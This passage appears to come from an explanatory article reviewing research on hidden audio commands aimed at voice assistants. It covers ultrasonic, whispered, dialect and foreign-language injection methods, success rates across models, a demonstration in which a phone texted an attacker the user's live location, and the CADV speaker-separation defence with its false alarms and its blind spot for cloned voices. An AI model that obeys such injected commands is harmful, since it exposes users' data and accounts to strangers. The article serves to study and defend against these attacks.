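| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 69.1% | 41.0% |
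| Fun-Audio-Chat | 87.5% | 53.1% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o audio | 83.0% | 49.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 59.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 82.0% | 55.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 79.5% | 56.4% | 26.4% |
| MiMo-Audio | 66.5% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 50.5% | 23.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 61.5% | 32.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 27.0% | 10.1% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the last two figures add up to more than 100%, so it must have carried out both commands in some trials. With one high-frequency method, 86.5% of attacks succeeded and the model got 51% of the users' tasks right, so it did both in at least 37.5% of those trials. A user who gets the route they asked for has little reason to check what else the phone did.

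Even when an attack failed, it often kept the model from doing what the user asked. Whispered commands succeeded less than 6% of the time on average, but they reduced the share of tasks done correctly from 76% to 23%. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues similarly found that adversarial background noise during a conversation made a model's answers much worse (*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*).

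### Security or weak hearing?

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite looks like the safest model in the table, with an attack success rate of 27%. But it got only 42% of ordinary tasks right when nobody was attacking it, and a model that often fails to carry out its user's commands will also fail to carry out an attacker's. Dividing each model's attack success rate by its score on ordinary tasks gives a rough correction:

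Gemini 3 Pro: 69.1 / 93 ≈ 0.74

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 27 / 42 ≈ 0.64

This correction removes most of the gap. It is crude, since a command is harder to make out under someone else's speech than alone, but it suggests that Flash-Lite's rate is low mainly because the model is weak.

Liu and colleagues describe a "capability paradox", in which stronger models are more sensitive to hidden commands. Across the 11 models, the correlation between ordinary performance and attack success is about 0.79, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without Flash-Lite, it falls to about 0.63. Eleven models are a small sample for such a conclusion, and several come from the same two companies. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is a clear exception, since it did as well as Gemini 3 Pro on ordinary tasks but attacks on it succeeded only 45% of the time.

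Qwen3-Omni-Flash still isn't secure. A secure model would ignore the attacker's commands and complete the user's task, but Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed the task in only about a third of the attacked trials. No model completed it in more than 41%.

Tests with written attacks help to separate the two explanations, because every model can read the attacker's text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a study of a public competition with 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 language models, found minimal correlation between an agent's robustness and its model's capability or size. The *INFUSE* results are consistent with this. If stronger models were more willing to obey strangers, the pattern should appear in text too. The pattern in the audio tests therefore probably arises because stronger models hear more of the attacker's commands correctly.

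### Later models and a related test

Since these tests, OpenAI has announced GPT-Realtime-2 (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026) and released GPT-Live-1 (Engadget, *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*), which it says focuses better amid background noise. Google has released Gemini 4 Live. Nobody appears to have published AudioAgentSecurity results for any of these models.

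The closest later test is *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which stages conversations between two or three people and a voice assistant. In some, a person asks for something that only another speaker may authorise. The assistant should act if that speaker has approved it, refuse if they have rejected it, and check with them if they are undecided. OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2.1, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 86.5% of these cases in English, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 76%, and the small open model Gemma 4-12B passed about 43%.

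Xiong and colleagues then replaced the audio with a transcript that named each speaker. Gemma's score rose to 84%, so most of its failures had come from misidentifying who said what. Across these cases and others about keeping secrets, the two Gemini models they tested gained at most about ten percentage points and still failed 10% to 22% of the time. Better speaker recognition would not fix those remaining errors, because the transcript already identified the speakers.

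Stronger models also coped better with a harmless remark from a bystander while they were answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a correct answer in 86.5% of these cases, compared with 43.6% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. This is encouraging, but the bystander was not trying to give the assistant orders. The test also can't cover ultrasound, because its recordings use 24,000 samples a second and so can't capture frequencies above 12 kHz.

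### What the models received, and who judged them

The same limit makes it unclear whether AudioAgentSecurity's own ultrasonic samples reproduce ultrasonic attacks. At the usual 16,000 samples a second, a file can't hold sound above 8 kHz. A file with a higher rate could hold ultrasound, but sending it straight to a model would bypass the microphone that these attacks depend on.

Yet the DolphinAttack samples had the highest average success rate of all ten methods, 81.55%, so the models must have received something they could interpret as speech. Liu and colleagues may have simulated the microphone, or converting between sampling rates may have produced false lower frequencies. They give a formula for the ultrasound but do not explain what the files contained or what sampling rate they used. If the files held a clean copy of the command, the result shows how readily these models obey a second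 clear voice, but it is poor evidence of how often ultrasound gets through a real phone's microphone. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues instead sent near-ultrasonic prompts to language models through ordinary devices.

Liu and colleagues scored the trials with Qwen-Max, a language model from Alibaba, which compared each response with the answer to the same request without an attack. They acknowledge that such a judge can be biased, and three of the tested models also belong to the Qwen family. They do not report how often people agreed with Qwen-Max. Xiong and colleagues measured this for their own judge, a DeepSeek model, which agreed with people on 83% of decisions, while people agreed with one another on 79%.

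The tools were simulated too, and some were more dangerous than anything a real assistant is likely to have. One could corrupt all the user's media files, and another could remove the limit on bank transfers, though a real bank would presumably require more than a spoken request. Liu and colleagues warn that a recorded tool call does not prove that a real product would carry out the action. The success rates measure how often models selected the attacker's action, before any checks by an app or bank.

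### The tests on a Doubao phone

Some of the trials used real sound. With the attacker's source half a metre from the device, the average success rate fell from 69% when the source was straight ahead to 28% at a right angle. Liu and colleagues also tried foreign-language commands on three unnamed models at two, three, four and five metres, and reported success in ten of the 12 combinations of model and distance. These individual cases are too few to give a success rate for any distance.

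The researchers then recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, aged 20 to 40, to use a phone built around Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant. Each person asked about the weather and a travel route while the researchers played commands from the three families, ten times per family. The volunteers didn't know when the attacks would come or what form they would take. Inaudible commands worked about 60% of the time, and few people noticed them. Distorted signals were easier to notice. When commands were in dialects or foreign languages, people often noticed a voice but didn't understand the command.

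In one demonstration, the phone texted the attacker a link to the user's live location. The paper's text describes a noisy office but its illustration shows a quiet one, so it is unclear how much noise the attack overcame. Still, the demonstration shows that a product on sale could carry out a harmful command while its user was talking. The 600 trials involved 20 people and one type of phone, so they can't show how common such failures would be.

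Liu and colleagues reported the problem to the Doubao and Qwen teams but do not say that either has fixed it. They do not identify the speech model in the phone. ByteDance Seed's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) describes a newer model for the Doubao app that, according to the company, halves the rate of false responses in noisy settings. The model can also use background sound to help with a request, for example by combining a broadcast about Hangzhou with the user's plan to visit the city. This gives strangers' audio some influence over the answer. ByteDance Seed's *SeedRealtime Audio-Visual Full-Duplex LLM Released* (2026) says that a later model ignores bystanders' chatter. ByteDance gives no results for deliberate attacks on either model.

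### CADV: separating and comparing the voices

Liu and colleagues tested two defences that add written instructions to the prompt. The defences only partly reduced attacks on Qwen3-Omni-Flash. A model that receives one mixed recording has no label showing which words are the user's.

Written instructions can work better when the attacker's material arrives through a separate channel. *Render Before Reading* (2026) kept the trusted instructions as text and converted only the untrusted material to speech. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 27.3% to 1.3% on GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% on Qwen3.5 Omni plus. A voice assistant can't separate trusted from untrusted material this way when the user and the attacker speak into the same microphone.

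Liu and colleagues therefore designed a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), which examines the sound before the model receives it. A neural network separates the recording into two tracks, one for the main voice, which CADV treats as the user's, and one for a possible second voice. CADV ignores the second track if it is too quiet compared with the first.

Another network turns each track into a vector that describes the speaker's voice. CADV compares the two vectors, a and b, by the angle between them:

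similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the similarity is 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Real voice vectors contain many more numbers. If the similarity falls below a threshold, CADV classifies the audio as two people speaking. The threshold changes with the relative loudness of the second track, because a faint voice gives a less reliable vector.

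Finally, a speech recogniser transcribes the second track, and CADV discards laughter, interjections and very short fragments. It blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful speech. CADV is meant to find commands, but the published rule only checks the text's length and compares it with a list of noises, so it could treat a colleague's remark about the budget as an attack.

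The table gives the average success rates before and after CADV.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DolphinAttack | 81.55% | 33.95% |
| Pulse | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| High frequency | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| Dialect | 56.18% | 18.82% |
| Noise texture | 48.95% | 6.18% |
| Fast speech | 42.32% | 20.36% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 32.95% | 2.32% |
| Inverted spectrum | 7.59% | 0.68% |
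| Whisper | 5.77% | 0.55% |

The average success rate across the ten methods fell from about 49% to 14%. DolphinAttack remained the most successful. Liu and colleagues write that CADV detects it especially well, but if 34% of these attacks still succeeded, CADV blocked at most 66% of them.

### Seven false alarms in 20 requests

To measure false positives, the researchers mixed harmless requests with recordings of everyday places, using 200 requests for each place. CADV flagged none of the requests in a station, one in street traffic, two on a bus and three in a park. It flagged 28 (14%) in a cafeteria and 70 (35%) in a small meeting room with several people talking.

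At that last rate, someone who makes 20 requests during a meeting can expect CADV to block seven of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.65²⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The errors would probably cluster, since people in a meeting talk at some times and not at others, but the expected number would still be seven. In the cafeteria it would be about three.

Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious request instead of blocking it. Seven refusals would then become requests for confirmation. If the user has to answer aloud, an attacker can answer too, as the attacker did with a recording in Alexa versus Alexa.

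A second voice can also be useful. *Still Between Us?* (2026) lists interruptions that an assistant should act on, including corrections, extra details and warnings that a plan won't work. If one person asks for directions to a museum and a friend says it is closed on Mondays, a good assistant would take the friend's remark into account, but CADV might block the whole request.

### When the second voice sounds like the user

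CADV does not need a stored sample of the owner's voice, so it also works for guests and shared devices. However, it looks only for a difference between the two voices, so it may miss an attack that uses a recording of the user or a good synthetic copy. If the similarity between the voice vectors stays above the threshold, CADV treats the two voices as one speaker, even if a friend of the user could tell that the copy was fake.

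Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave replayed and cloned voices to future work, so the results in the table come from attacks that did not try to imitate the user. Such imitation is feasible, since SUAD already sends ultrasonic commands in a copy of the victim's voice, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* lists custom voice replication among the features for developers.

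Other measures are meant to make the model itself ignore bystanders. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) trained a model to understand the main speaker without revealing what others said. The model scored 91.7% on a measure combining both, compared with 75.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the bystanders in that test were not attacking the assistant. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* describes a setting that makes the model answer only speech directed at the device. An attacker's command is also directed at the device, so the setting may not block it.

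*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of audio agents, points out that neither approach establishes whether a speaker has the authority to affect the task. It recommends keeping a record of each sound's source through transcription and every later step, so that the software approving an action can check where the command came from. To guard against cloned voices, the record would need evidence other than the voice, such as the direction of the sound or a tap on the user's unlocked phone.
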